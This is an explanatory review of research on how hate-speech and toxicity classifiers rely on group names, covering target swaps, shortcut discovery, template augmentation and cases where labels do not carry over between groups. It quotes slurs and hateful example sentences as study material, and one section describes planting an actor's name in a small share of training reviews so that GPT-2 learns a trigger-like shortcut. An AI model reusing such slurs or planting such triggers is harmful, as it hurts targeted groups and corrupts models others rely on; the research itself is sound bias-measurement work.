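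Jin and colleagues tested HateBERT, the toxicity classifier ToxDect-roberta, Perspective API's "identity attack" score, and two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta adapted to screen content. All five gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. The largest shift was 33.9 percentage points, for Black people, in ToxDect-roberta, which its developers had trained specifically to reduce this kind of bias. The larger Llama Guard model showed less bias than the smaller one.

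Swapping the group name shows that the name changes the score, but not how many real mistakes result. Jin and colleagues therefore ran the same classifiers on the more varied sentences that GPT-3.5 had written. The table gives the percentage of hateful sentences that each classifier caught.

| Classifier | Muslims | Black people | Immigrants | Women | Disabled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 85 | 86 | 76 | 59 | 61 |
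| ToxDect-roberta | 97 | 96 | 36 | 25 | 23 |
| Perspective API | 95 | 97 | 58 | 62 | 55 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 95 | 94 | 81 | 79 | 76 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 99 | 98 | 79 | 83 | 93 |

Most of the groups whose names lowered the scores in the swap are also groups whose attackers escape detection. This is weak evidence on its own, because the sentences about women may be harder to classify. Jin and colleagues strengthened it by subtracting each group's $b_g$ from the scores of sentences about that group. With Perspective API, this raised the share of attacks caught from 62% to 78% for women and from 55% to 75% for disabled people, while the share of flagged sentences that were hateful fell by only two or three points. So a shift measured on templates accounted for a good part of the misses on different kinds of sentences. The correction did almost nothing for ToxDect-roberta or Llama Guard,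 because their scores cluster near 0 and 1, where a small adjustment rarely changes the verdict.

The study also looked at emotion and stereotypes. GPT-4 labelled the emotion in each GPT-written sentence. The table shows the percentage of harmless sentences that four of the classifiers got right.

| Classifier | Positive emotion (811 sentences) | Negative emotion (523 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 91 | 32 |
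| ToxDect-roberta | 85 | 48 |
| Perspective API | 95 | 83 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 98 | 94 |

HateBERT's 59-point gap is larger than any effect of swapping the name, but the two figures are not comparable. Jin and colleagues changed only the name, whereas harmless sentences with negative emotion differ from cheerful ones in many ways. Many of the negative sentences object to hate and repeat its vocabulary, so HateBERT may have reacted to the anger or to the quoted words.

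Jin and colleagues used a language model to rate how warm and how competent each stereotype sentence made the group appear, then sorted the sentences into ten clusters by these ratings. Perspective API was more accurate on clusters with extreme ratings than on those near the middle, and the other classifiers showed a similar trend. This too is a correlation, across only ten clusters. It suggests that classifiers are most accurate on blunt statements, whichever group is targeted, and that the group's name is more likely to determine the result when the stereotype is mild.

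Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five widely used commercial moderation services and found that they still often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. All five let through too much implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and flagged too much harmless content about the same people. An average shift like $b_g$ would not reveal both errors, because it combines everything about a group into one number.

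A target swap also tests only the groups its designers included, so researchers need separate tests with unseen targets to find out how a classifier treats other groups.

### Removing names from real comments

The procedure in *UNMASK* uses neither invented sentences nor a fixed list of groups. The study ran it on toxicity comments and on the inference task where BERT and RoBERTa relied on shared words. The toxicity data are about 269,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform, many of which mention no group.

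A language model first reads batches of comments without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "contains a religious keyword", each written as a small program that returns true or false for any comment. Researchers use statistical tests to keep the patterns that are associated with the toxic label in one part of the data and again in another. They then check whether the classifier calls harmless comments toxic more often when they contain the pattern. Finally, a language model edits comments to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, a second model checks the edits, and the researchers record how far the classifier's predicted probability of toxicity falls.

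From 1,695 proposals, the procedure arrived at ten patterns. Six contained identity terms, although nobody had told the system which groups mattered. A simpler method that ranked single words by their association with toxicity produced only insults. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's toxic probability by these amounts:

| Pattern removed | Fall in toxic probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|
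| Derogatory words such as "idiot" | 66.8 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | 49.4 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | 48.5 |
| Religious keywords | 43.0 |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 |
| Interjections | 24.3 |

RoBERTa's figures were within about four points of these.

The falls are much larger than the shifts in the target swap, but they are upper limits. When a comment contained several of the patterns, the language model removed them together, so some of the fall credited to a religious keyword may be due to an insult in the same comment. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, every pattern except interjections, nine of the ten, still had a significant effect on BERT. There is therefore good evidence that BERT depends on identity terms, but how strongly it does so is uncertain. Deleting a name also changes a comment more than swapping it does, because the comment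 may no longer be about any group.

The top row of the table raises a different problem. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so a classifier that responds to "idiot" is working as intended. In a check on film reviews, *UNMASK* found no shortcuts among words such as "excellent" and explained that such words are what the task measures. By the same reasoning, insults should not count as shortcuts for toxicity. The procedure shows that a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether that dependence is appropriate.

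### Looking inside the classifier

Researchers can also examine how the model processes the name between input and score. One method, sampling and occlusion, estimates a word's contribution to a single prediction by masking the word while varying its neighbours. Researchers can use concept-sensitivity tests to look for an effect across many texts.

Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) applied such a test in *Towards Procedural Fairness* to find out whether a toxicity classifier based on RoBERTa used the sentiment of a sentence in the same way for every group. The classifier's developer had already tried to remove identity bias by training it towards a target that combined overall AUC with AUCs for individual groups.

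They began by writing sentences of the form "[GROUP] are [ADJECTIVE]", with 100 adjectives for each of five levels from very negative to very positive. The classifier turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the average over 50 of these sentences gives a direction, $v$, that stands for one level of sentiment about one group. They then took 1,000 random tweets. For each tweet, with internal representation $r$, they calculated whether a tiny step in the direction $v$ would raise the toxicity output $h$:

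$$S = \nabla h(r) \cdot v$$

A positive $S$ means it would. The sensitivity score is the share of tweets with a positive $S$, averaged over 100 versions of $v$.

When the subject was "They", the classifier responded appropriately to the adjective's sentiment. Its sensitivity was 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for negative ones, and zero for neutral and positive ones. With "Gay people", "Black people" or "Muslims" as the subject, sensitivity stayed high at every level, including very positive. A sentence such as "Black people are wonderful" pushed the classifier towards a toxic verdict. With "Disabled people", by contrast, even very negative adjectives had no effect. For women, the classifier responded to sentiment much as it did for "They".

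The sentences about "They" have the same structure, so the structure cannot explain the difference. The result also shows that a classifier can do well on group-level AUCs while still giving the name more weight than the context. But the score measures only how many tweets would move towards toxicity, not how far, so a value near 1 could reflect a small push on almost every tweet. Nejadgholi and colleagues used only one sentence pattern, and their method requires access to the classifier's internal layers, which commercial services do not usually provide.

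*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) identified which components of a network carry a name's influence, something a concept-sensitivity test does not do. It studied the names of actors in film reviews, not of groups in hate speech. Using film reviews let the researchers plant the shortcut themselves and know exactly how strong it was. They inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify the reviews.

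When only 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, inserting the name of the actor associated with negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. Inserting the name of the actor associated with positive reviews lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, GPT-2 misclassified every review that named the actor associated with the opposite label. Even a rarer name that matched the label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by four points. Group names in Wiegand and colleagues' collection of abusive posts were about as closely associated with abuse as that name was with its label.

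To trace how the planted name affected the output, Eshuijs and colleagues ran GPT-2 on a review containing the name and again with a random name in its place, saving the internal values from the second run. They then repeated the first run with one component's values replaced by the saved ones. If the output changed, that component carried some of the name's influence. The name affected the output mainly through the network's early processing of it and through a few attention heads in the last layers, which are components that copy information from some words to the position of another. These heads picked up the name and pushed the output towards the label associated with it, regardless of the rest of the review.

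Switching those heads off cut the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point. This is good evidence that the heads cause most of the error, although the traced route alone reproduced only 57% of the planted name's effect on positive reviews.

The same mechanism may not exist in a hate-speech classifier. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can settle on a label before the end of a review, whereas BERT processes all the words together. GPT-2 also learned its planted association from a few dozen reviews, but group names already have associations from pretraining, as Steed and colleagues found with RoBERTa. Those associations may be spread across more of the network and harder to disable.

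## How are context-sensitive and transitive labels meant to break the habit?

Most of the training data described so far has one label per post. Suppose annotators mark "The mayor thanked [GROUP A], but [GROUP B] are a plague" as hateful. The label covers the whole sentence, so training pushes a classifier to associate both names with hate, although only one group is attacked. Researchers at SIFT, a company in Minneapolis, have worked on two remedies since 2021. They label each target according to what the text says about it and add training sentences that differ only in the target.

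### Labelling the target instead of the post

In *Toward Transformer-Based NLP for Extracting Psychosocial Indicators of Moral Disengagement*, Friedman, Magnusson and colleagues (2021) began with 378 short examples from five sources: tweets about ISIS, a Twitter collection annotated for moral sentiment, posts from Gab, news quotes related to the El Paso gunman's manifesto, and posts from a forum for incels (men who call themselves involuntarily celibate). Three researchers marked the phrases in each example that referred to people, groups, places or ideologies, as well as any harmful events, and recorded who caused each event and who suffered from it. Two cognitive scientists then gave each phrase whichever of six labels applied: dehumanised, condemned, justified, responsible, harmed or violent.

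A context-sensitive label depends on what the text says about its target. For Friedman, Magnusson and colleagues, a phrase counted as dehumanised if the text described its target as an animal, disease, toxin, disaster, demon or machine. One of their examples, adapted from news quotes, includes the phrase "these migrants from Central America flooding the southern border". The trained model labelled "these migrants" as dehumanised, which they attribute mainly to "flooding", because that is what water does in a natural disaster. The word "migrants" would not get the label in a sentence about migrants opening a bakery.

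In the same sentence, the model labelled "the southern border" as harmed and gave "Central America" none of the six labels. A single label for the whole post would not record that difference.

Context does not always determine the label. Another example contained an incel slur that portrays women as machines, and the slur dehumanises them regardless of the rest of the sentence. Replacing the slur with an ordinary group name would change the correct label.

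The model's design allows it to use context but doesn't force it to. BERT first turns every word into a list of numbers, $e$, that depends on the whole sentence. For a phrase running from word $j$ to word $k$, the model then joins three lists together:

$$x = [\max(e_j, \ldots, e_k);\; e_0;\; w_\ell]$$

The first part of $x$ takes the largest value in each position across the phrase's word vectors. The second, $e_0$, represents the entire text, and $w_\ell$ encodes the number of words in the phrase. A linear classifier calculates the six labels from $x$. Context can influence the labels through $e_0$ and the phrase's word vectors, but the group name can still influence them too.

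Friedman, Magnusson and colleagues split the examples into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine. On a scale of 0 to 100, its F1 score was 84 for finding the people, groups and places, but only 50 for the label "dehumanised", which occurred 295 times. About half of the model's "dehumanised" labels were correct, and it missed about half of the phrases that should have had one. The researchers called the results preliminary. They had not yet measured how well annotators agreed or tested the model on a source left out of training, such as the incel forum. They also did not report replacing "flooding" with a harmless verb, so "migrants" may have contributed more to the "dehumanised" label than they thought.

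Later datasets are much larger. Assenmacher and colleagues had crowdworkers and experts label 16,000 Twitter and Reddit items in two languages, both as whole texts and phrase by phrase. Models they fine-tuned on this data did better than leading models given only instructions or a few examples.

### Scoring several targets in one text

A yes-or-no label cannot distinguish mild disapproval from loathing. *Towards a Multi-Entity Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis for Characterizing Directed Social Regard* (Zheng, Friedman and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the labels with ratings from 0 to 5 on nine scales, including opposition, advocacy, dehumanisation and empathy. Three annotators recruited online rated more than 24,000 targets and events in 2,907 short texts, most from the same kinds of sources as before.

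One example begins "I vomit on you and all your lost sheep". The model scored "I", "you" and "your lost sheep" separately, and gave a dehumanisation score only to the last of these. The writer is also hostile to "you", but doesn't describe that person as an animal.

The annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.67 for opposition, 0.59 for dehumanisation and slightly below 0 for empathy. Only opposition and violence reached 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

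The results reveal little about how well the model recognised dehumanisation. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 0.65 points, one of the lowest of the nine. But annotators gave a dehumanisation rating above zero in only 3% to 5% of cases, and a low error is easy to achieve when almost every answer is zero. If 4% of targets had a rating of 3 and the rest had 0, a program that always answered 0 would have an error of

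$$\sqrt{0.04 \times 3^2} = 0.6.$$

Zheng and colleagues also reported an $R^2$ of 0.130 for dehumanisation. $R^2$ normally measures how much of the variation in human ratings a model explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. But all nine of their $R^2$ values equal the matching error divided by five, the length of the rating scale. They are almost certainly the same errors expressed as a fraction of the scale, and do not measure how much of the variation the model explained.

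### Why separate labels are not enough

Even accurate context-sensitive labels leave room for the name shortcut if a group always appears in the same sort of context. Suppose that every training text about [GROUP A] contains the phrase "are a pest", and that annotators score the writer's regard for the group at −0.8, on a scale from −1 (opposed) to 1 (advocated). A very simple model adds up one weight for the name and one for the phrase. To fit the data, it needs

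$$w_A + w_{\text{pest}} = -0.8.$$

The correct solution is 0 for the name and −0.8 for the phrase, but any other pair with the same sum fits equally well. Training starts with both weights at zero and corrects them a little at a time. Since the name and the phrase occur in exactly the same examples, each correction changes both weights by the same amount:

$$w_A \leftarrow w_A - 0.2\,(w_A + w_{\text{pest}} + 0.8),$$

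and likewise for $w_{\text{pest}}$. After one step both weights are −0.16, after two they are −0.256, and they eventually settle at −0.4. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general rule. When a linear model of this kind starts from zero and many solutions fit, training converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here the even split has a sum of 0.32, and the correct solution has 0.64.

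The even split produces both errors associated with the name shortcut. A harmless mention of [GROUP A] scores −0.4 when it should score 0. A text that calls an unseen target a pest also scores −0.4, which is half of what it should score.

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) used a similar linear model to show that even an unlimited supply of such examples would not help.

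More varied hostility can even make the shortcut worse. If four texts insult [GROUP A] in four different ways, the name occurs in all four, but each insult occurs in only one. The smallest weights that fit are then −0.64 for the name and −0.16 for each insult.

The proposed remedy is a target swap. Copy "[GROUP A] are a pest", replace the name with [GROUP B], and keep the score of −0.8. A label that stays the same after such a swap is a transitive label, in the sense that it passes from one target to another. In symbols, if $y(c, g)$ is the correct score for target $g$ in context $c$, the label is transitive when

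$$y(c, g) = y(c, g') \quad \text{for every pair of targets } g \text{ and } g'.$$

Transitive labels pair the same context with many group names, and context-sensitive labels let the same name have different scores in different contexts. The table shows how both affect the simple model.

| Training examples | Harmless mention of [GROUP A] (correct: 0) | "Are a pest" about an unseen target (correct: −0.8) |
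|---|---|---|
| [GROUP A] with "are a pest" | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| [GROUP A] with "are a pest" and three other insults | −0.64 | −0.16 |
| Two groups, each with "are a pest" | −0.27 | −0.53 |
| Ten groups, each with "are a pest" | −0.07 | −0.73 |
| Ten groups, each with all four insults | −0.23 | −0.57 |
| [GROUP A] with "are a pest", plus one harmless mention of [GROUP A] scored 0 | 0 | −0.80 |

Swapping moves most of the weight from the name to the phrase, but never all of it. If $n$ names each occur with $m$ insults, the weight on each name is

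$$-0.8 \times \frac{m}{m + n},$$

which approaches zero only as the number of names grows. A wider range of insults therefore calls for a wider range of names.

A single harmless sentence works better here than nine swaps. It forces the weight on [GROUP A] to zero, so the phrase must account for the whole −0.8. Dixon and colleagues applied the same reasoning in their repair, which added harmless passages with identity terms. That reasoning also suggests that swapped sentences should include friendly and neutral contexts as well as hostile ones.

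Real networks are harder to correct than the simple model, where an unseen target's name has no weight, because pretraining may already have given that name one, as Steed and colleagues' experiments with RoBERTa suggest. If that weight were −0.3, a harmless mention of the target would score −0.3 even after training had corrected every other name. Swapping could reduce that error only if it taught the network to ignore names in general. A model with a separate weight for each name cannot learn this, but a neural network might, because it represents similar names in similar ways.

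### The risk of using too few contexts

Swapping is meant to keep a model's prediction the same when only an irrelevant feature of the input changes. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) calls this property counterfactual invariance and warns that altered examples may fail to produce it when the person or program writing them guesses one likely context and leaves out the others.

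Joshi and He examined a related problem with the reverse of a target swap. Their edits change the part of a sentence that determines the label and leave the rest alone. For example, given the premise that two children are eating a pizza, an editor changes "the two children are eating something" to "the two children are drinking something", which does not follow from the premise.

In their linear model, editing every feature that determines the label removes all weight from the irrelevant features. But if the edits change only some of the features that determine the label, the others look irrelevant too, because they stay the same while the label changes. The model then learns to ignore useful features, and can do worse than it would with no edited examples.

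RoBERTa had the same weakness. After training on 700 sentence pairs and 700 edited versions with added words, it correctly classified 79% of similar edits but only 55% of edits that changed a negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples correctly classified 69% of the negation edits. Training on edits that replaced whole phrases generalized better to other kinds of edits, probably because phrase replacement covers many kinds of change.

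These experiments concerned logical inference, but the lesson plausibly applies to hate speech. If the added sentences express hostility only in words such as "unacceptable" and "forbidden", a model could learn to rely on those words and give less weight to a verb like "flooding".

### Templates based on norms

The SIFT researchers add sentences made from templates to the human-labelled training data, a method they call norm-based data augmentation. Friedman, Zheng and Steinmetz introduced it in 2024 in *Debiasing Multi-Entity Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Norm-Based Data Augmentation*.

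Malle (2020), in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, describes a norm as an instruction to act in a certain way in a certain context, backed by the belief that the community demands it. Norm language suits templates because the choice of words shows how strong the attitude is. Malle asked people recruited online to rank and rate such words. In the last of four studies, which used a scale from 1 to 11, "suggested" averaged 5.4 as a demand to do something, "expected" 8.9 and "required" 10.3. Among prohibitions, "frowned upon" averaged 4.3, "unacceptable" 7.3 and "forbidden" 10.6. People agreed closely on the order of the words.

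To take an invented example, someone writing a template could give "Supporting [TARGET] is encouraged" a score of 0.5 and "Supporting [TARGET] is forbidden" a score of −0.9. They then insert a long list of targets into both sentences and keep the scores, so nobody has to rate the resulting sentences one by one. Every target now occurs in both a favourable and an unfavourable context, and every context occurs with many targets.

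The scores still involve some guesswork. Malle's participants rated how strongly a community wants people to do or avoid something, which is not quite the same as a writer's regard for a group. Malle also left open whether the gaps between words are equal and whether a word keeps its strength when it describes a different action. The method also assumes that the labels are transitive, an assumption that fails when a phrase is an insult to one group and harmless to another.

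### Testing the approach on a larger dataset

*Directed Social Regard* (Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the approach so far. Its dataset has 13,893 marked phrases in 1,838 texts from eight sources. Besides extremist and abusive posts, it includes Reddit posts, *New York Times* articles and comments, and tweets about the 2017 French presidential election. This wider range addresses a weakness that Zheng and colleagues acknowledged in their own data, which contained few positive or moderate attitudes.

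Four part-time workers scored the phrases over eight weeks and met regularly with the researchers to discuss difficult cases. They used three scales from −1 to 1:

- opposed to advocated: whether the writer wants to hinder or defend the target;
- harmful to helpful: whether the writer regards the target as a source of harm or help to others;
- victimised to aided: whether the writer regards others as harming or helping the target.

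In "How can they do this to the children??", the model scores "they" as opposed and harmful, and "children" as advocated and victimised. A single score for the sentence would mix these attitudes.

Agreement was 0.91 on the first scale, 0.71 on the second and 0.73 on the third. These cannot be compared with the lower 2022 figures, because the researchers calculated them after removing scores that broke the instructions and reviewing the phrases that annotators disagreed on most. The test data went through the same filter, so the model was not tested on many of the most disputed phrases.

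The dataset has no separate scale for dehumanisation. The annotators' guidelines treat it as an extreme form of opposition, so a score near −1 could mean that the writer calls people vermin or passionately opposes a policy. The scale may also miss the cold, mechanistic form that Haslam described, since a manager who writes about workers as interchangeable parts may not oppose them. Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues suggest reading the scales together, because a writer who presents a target as victimised but also opposes it may be belittling its suffering. They did not test whether such combinations match human judgements of dehumanisation.

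One model finds the phrases that refer to targets, and a second model scores them. The second model uses a pretrained language model to encode the whole text once as numbers, then combines the numbers for each phrase into a list of fixed length. Further layers turn that list into the three scores. As in the 2021 design, the numbers for a phrase reflect both its own words and the sentence around it.

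To weaken the influence of the names, the researchers added template sentences that varied the target, using examples such as Russia, Nigeria, the World Health Organization and free speech, but kept the context and scores the same. They then tested the scoring model on a held-out tenth of the human-scored texts. The table gives $R^2$ for several versions. DeBERTa is a newer relative of BERT.

| Model | Opposed–advocated | Victimised–aided | Harmful–helpful |
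|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| DeBERTa, base size | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| DeBERTa, base size, with templates | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| DeBERTa, large | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| DeBERTa, large, with templates | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), fine-tuned | 0.75 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o, given ten examples | 0.39 | not tested | not tested |

The templates improved $R^2$ on every scale for both sizes of DeBERTa. Most of the gains were small, and the largest, from 0.45 to 0.57, is hard to interpret. If $R^2$ were the share of variation explained, that rise would cut the typical error by about 12%, from 0.12 to no more than 0.11, but the reported error stayed at 0.12. The researchers describe $R^2$ as a measure of correlation, and a squared correlation can rise when predictions rise and fall more consistently with the human scores, even if they get no closer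 to them. The researchers report one figure per model and no margin of error.

In these tests, the templates did not reduce accuracy on familiar data, although discouraging a useful shortcut might have done so. The results don't show that the templates removed the name shortcut, because the test texts are a random sample from the same eight sources, and using the name can still improve a model's score there. It is also unclear why accuracy rose. The templates may have taught the model to use context, or they may only have given it more examples of how people write about harm and help. Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues report no control like the random passages that Dixon and colleagues used. They also did not hold any group out of the training data, so the results don't show how the model treats unseen targets.

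The comparison with larger language models was uneven. GPT-4o saw ten scored examples with each request, while the other models learned from about 1,650 texts. Llama learned from the same texts as DeBERTa and did about as well as DeBERTa's smaller versions, although it has several times as many parameters as the large version. The researchers suspect that Llama and GPT-4o were at a disadvantage because they had to write their scores as text, whereas DeBERTa produced numbers directly and training could correct it according to the size of each error. Neither Llama nor GPT-4o received the template sentences, so the comparison doesn't show whether swapping would help them.

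Better evidence that the system uses context comes from tests on other researchers' data. Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues ran it on tweets about the All Lives Matter movement and tweets about the Baltimore protests, and compared its scores for the same words. The median score for "officer" was 0.6 higher in the All Lives Matter tweets than in the other collections, and 0.3 lower in the Baltimore tweets. A model that used only the name would have scored the word the same everywhere. But nobody checked these scores against human ratings, and a model that relied partly on the name could have produced the same contrast.

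## When does a label not carry over from one group to another?

A target swap mislabels a training example when the meaning of the sentence depends on whom it is about. "[GROUP] are a pest" carries little risk because it is hostile toward any group. But some sentences are harmless about one group and an attack on another, and some abuse counts as hate speech only when its target belongs to a protected group.

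### Definitions that require a protected group

In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 language model to turn broad concepts into structured definitions. For hate-based rhetoric, one version began with a pattern: text that refers to a [TARGET_GROUP] and conveys a [HATE_EXPRESSION] towards it. The target group must be people who share a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or disability. The hate expression can be a slur, a negative stereotype or dehumanisation, among other things.

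If a sentence is hate speech against one religious group, it is still hate speech when another religious group is substituted, because the target is still a protected group. Plumbers are not a protected group, so "Plumbers are vermin" is not hate speech, although it is still toxic and dehumanising. *HateCheck* likewise labels abuse of artists as non-hateful.

Whether a label stays correct when one target replaces another therefore depends on what the label measures. The template sentences from SIFT could include targets as varied as Russia and free speech because their labels measured the writer's regard for the target, and a writer can oppose or defend anything. If a developer filled the same templates with professions and labelled them as hate speech, the classifier would learn to ignore the definition's requirement that the target be a protected group.

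A definition does not always make clear which groups count as targets. An expert who reviewed the definition for Agarwal and colleagues found that its general description of a target group did not match its list of permitted values. Migration status, for instance, appeared only in the list, so replacing a religious group with migrants would keep the label according to the list but not according to the description. The expert gave the definition 1 out of 5 for clarity, though this was the judgement of one person, who was also a co-author. The mismatch appeared only in the AI-written definitions, but a version that the researchers adapted from published guidelines for labelling Gab posts also scored 1 for clarity.

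### Insults that fit only one group

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) begin *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* with an error that target swaps are good at exposing. A toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02, though the two sentences should get the same score. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" should get different scores, because only the first is a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals, where a counterfactual is a copy of a text with the identity term changed. They warn that forcing the scores of such a pair to match can harm the more vulnerable group.

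Many asymmetric pairs involve stereotypes or older tropes. The claim that [GROUP] secretly control the banks repeats a long-standing conspiracy theory if the group is Jews, but is merely odd if the group is Methodists. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) builds test questions from such cases. One pairs a joke about Africans needing loans to buy food with the same joke about Europeans, and the expected answer is that the first is more harmful. The paper likewise treats assuming a Muslim is a terrorist as more harmful than assuming an atheist is one.

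Some people will reject that reasoning, which Wang and colleagues present as a value judgement that users of their test need not share. Their main practical argument is that moderators usually decide how urgently to escalate a post as well as whether to remove it, so a difference in degree matters even when both posts break the rules. Much of the disagreement is about what the label records. An accusation of terrorism expresses about the same hostility towards anyone, so a label for the writer's attitude can carry over, but a label for the harm done cannot if the accusation does more damage to people who already face it.

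Asymmetric cases also show why ignoring the name is not always the right fix. For example, a trope might need to score −0.8 about [GROUP A] but 0 about [GROUP B], while a neutral phrase should score 0 about both. A simple model that adds one weight for the name and one for the phrase cannot score all four sentences correctly. To score both neutral sentences 0, it must give the two names the same weight, but then the trope also scores the same for both groups.

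| Sentence | Correct score | Closest fit with separate weights | Score after training on a target swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trope about [GROUP A] | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Neutral phrase about [GROUP A] | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Trope about [GROUP B] | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Neutral phrase about [GROUP B] | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The closest fit (the one with the smallest total squared error) scores a harmless mention of [GROUP A] as slightly hostile, which is the name shortcut again. The target swap removes that error but creates a larger one, because it teaches the model that the trope is an attack on [GROUP B] too. To get all four cases right, a model has to associate hostility with the combination of name and phrase. BERT can do this, but only if its training data includes correctly labelled examples of the combination.

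Garg and colleagues trained a classifier to disregard such combinations by penalising it for giving different scores to a comment and a copy with the group name swapped. With the strongest penalty, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that swapping the group name would change the correct label. The new classifier also caught 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, and none of those had an asymmetric counterfactual.

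Asymmetry can therefore account for about a third of the new misses. The original classifier may have flagged some of the other 56 comments only because they named a group. A classifier that relies on a group's name will flag some real attacks on that group because of the name alone, and will miss them once it stops relying on the name.

### Names that are insults

Some words both name a group and insult it, so a single word meets both parts of the definition of hate speech. For example, "foid" is an incel slur that portrays women as machines. "Two foids moved in next door" is dehumanising even though every other word is harmless, and a classifier that had learned to ignore group names would miss it.

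The difference between "gay" and "homosexual" is subtler. Both words can refer to the same people, but Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the *New York Times* used them in increasingly different ways between 1986 and 2015. For each year, they represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appeared near it, so that words used in similar contexts had similar numbers. They then looked up the closest matches for "gay" and "homosexual".

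| Year | Among the words closest to "gay" | Among the words closest to "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | homophobia, feminist, suffrage | premarital, promiscuity, polygamy |
| 2015 | marriage, couples, equality | adultery, pedophilia, abhorrent |

Over the 30 years, the verbs used with each word also came to imply a more favourable attitude towards people or things described as "gay" and a less favourable one towards those described as "homosexual".

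Part of this divergence probably reflects the newspaper's rules. By 2013 it allowed "homosexual" only in references to sexual activity or clinical orientation, and in quotations and paraphrases. In 2014 the word appeared in 208 of the paragraphs that the researchers analysed, compared with 3,669 for "gay". The remaining uses may have come disproportionately from opponents of gay rights whom the newspaper quoted.

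A survey experiment that Mendelsohn and colleagues cite gives more direct evidence that the word itself matters. In 2012, Smith and colleagues asked some people about "gay and lesbian rights" and others about "homosexual rights". Those who read "homosexual" expressed less support, and the difference came mainly from people with strongly authoritarian attitudes.

A classifier could reasonably treat the choice of "homosexual" as weak evidence of hostility, enough to decide an ambiguous case but not to label a harmless comment toxic. The first version of Perspective API's classifier gave the word far too much weight, scoring harmless sentences that contained it as more toxic than toxic sentences that didn't. The right weight also depends on the source of the comments. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues counted, "gay" was more strongly associated with toxicity than "homosexual".

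People can make the same mistake as classifiers when they rate words in isolation. Mendelsohn and colleagues used a list of words rated for pleasantness from 0 to 1, in which "gay" scores 0.39, "heterosexual" 0.56 and "person" 0.65. They removed the terms for LGBTQ people before scoring paragraphs, because otherwise a paragraph would have seemed more negative simply for mentioning gay people.

### Terms that depend on the speaker

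Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves with affection or pride. The same sentence containing the slur may be abuse when an outsider says it. The correct label therefore depends on the speaker $s$ as well as the context $c$ and the target $g$, so it is $y(c, g, s)$ rather than $y(c, g)$.

A classifier that sees only the text cannot always label a sentence correctly when the right label depends on who is speaking. Suppose a sentence appears 100 times on a platform, 70 times as an attack on a group and 30 times as harmless speech by the group's members. The classifier must give all 100 the same label, so the best it can do is flag them all and be wrong about 30. It can do better only if it also has information about the speaker, from the rest of the post or the author's profile.

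Swapping the target group can make a label wrong. If annotators correctly label a sentence containing a reclaimed slur as harmless, and a program then replaces the slur with one for another group, the new sentence keeps the harmless label. But its imagined author may not belong to that group, so the sentence may now be an insult.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that if one definition separates reclaimed slurs from hostile ones and another counts both as profanity, labels based on the second cannot be used to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues list reclaimed slurs among the cases their test leaves out.

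### What an animal comparison is evidence of

Even where a label carries over, it may be unclear what a classifier should infer from a phrase such as "are vermin". On one common account, comparing people to animals makes an audience see them as less human, which weakens the usual restraint against harming them. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (Enock and Over, 2023) tested this account against the simpler one that the comparison just makes the group seem bad.

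In their first study, 208 people in the UK read quotations from voters about two fictional political parties. Seven of the ten quotations about one party called its members rats, snakes, vermin or other animals. The quotations about the other party were similarly critical but mentioned no animals. The researchers varied which party got the animal slurs, which set of sentences contained them and which party came first.

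Participants then rated members of each party on 20 traits. Some traits were uniquely human and others were shared with animals. Each kind included desirable and undesirable traits, such as "civilised" and "corrupt" among the uniquely human ones. Participants also said how strongly they would support four measures against each party, including a petition to dissolve it and limits on its funding.

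On a scale from 0 to 100, average support for these measures was 58.2 for the party that the voters had compared to animals and 47.3 for the other. Participants rated the first party lower on desirable traits and higher on undesirable ones, including undesirable traits that only humans have, but its overall ratings for uniquely human traits were not significantly lower. The more a participant's view of a party's desirability worsened, the more their support for harm rose, while changes in their ratings of uniquely human traits barely predicted that support.

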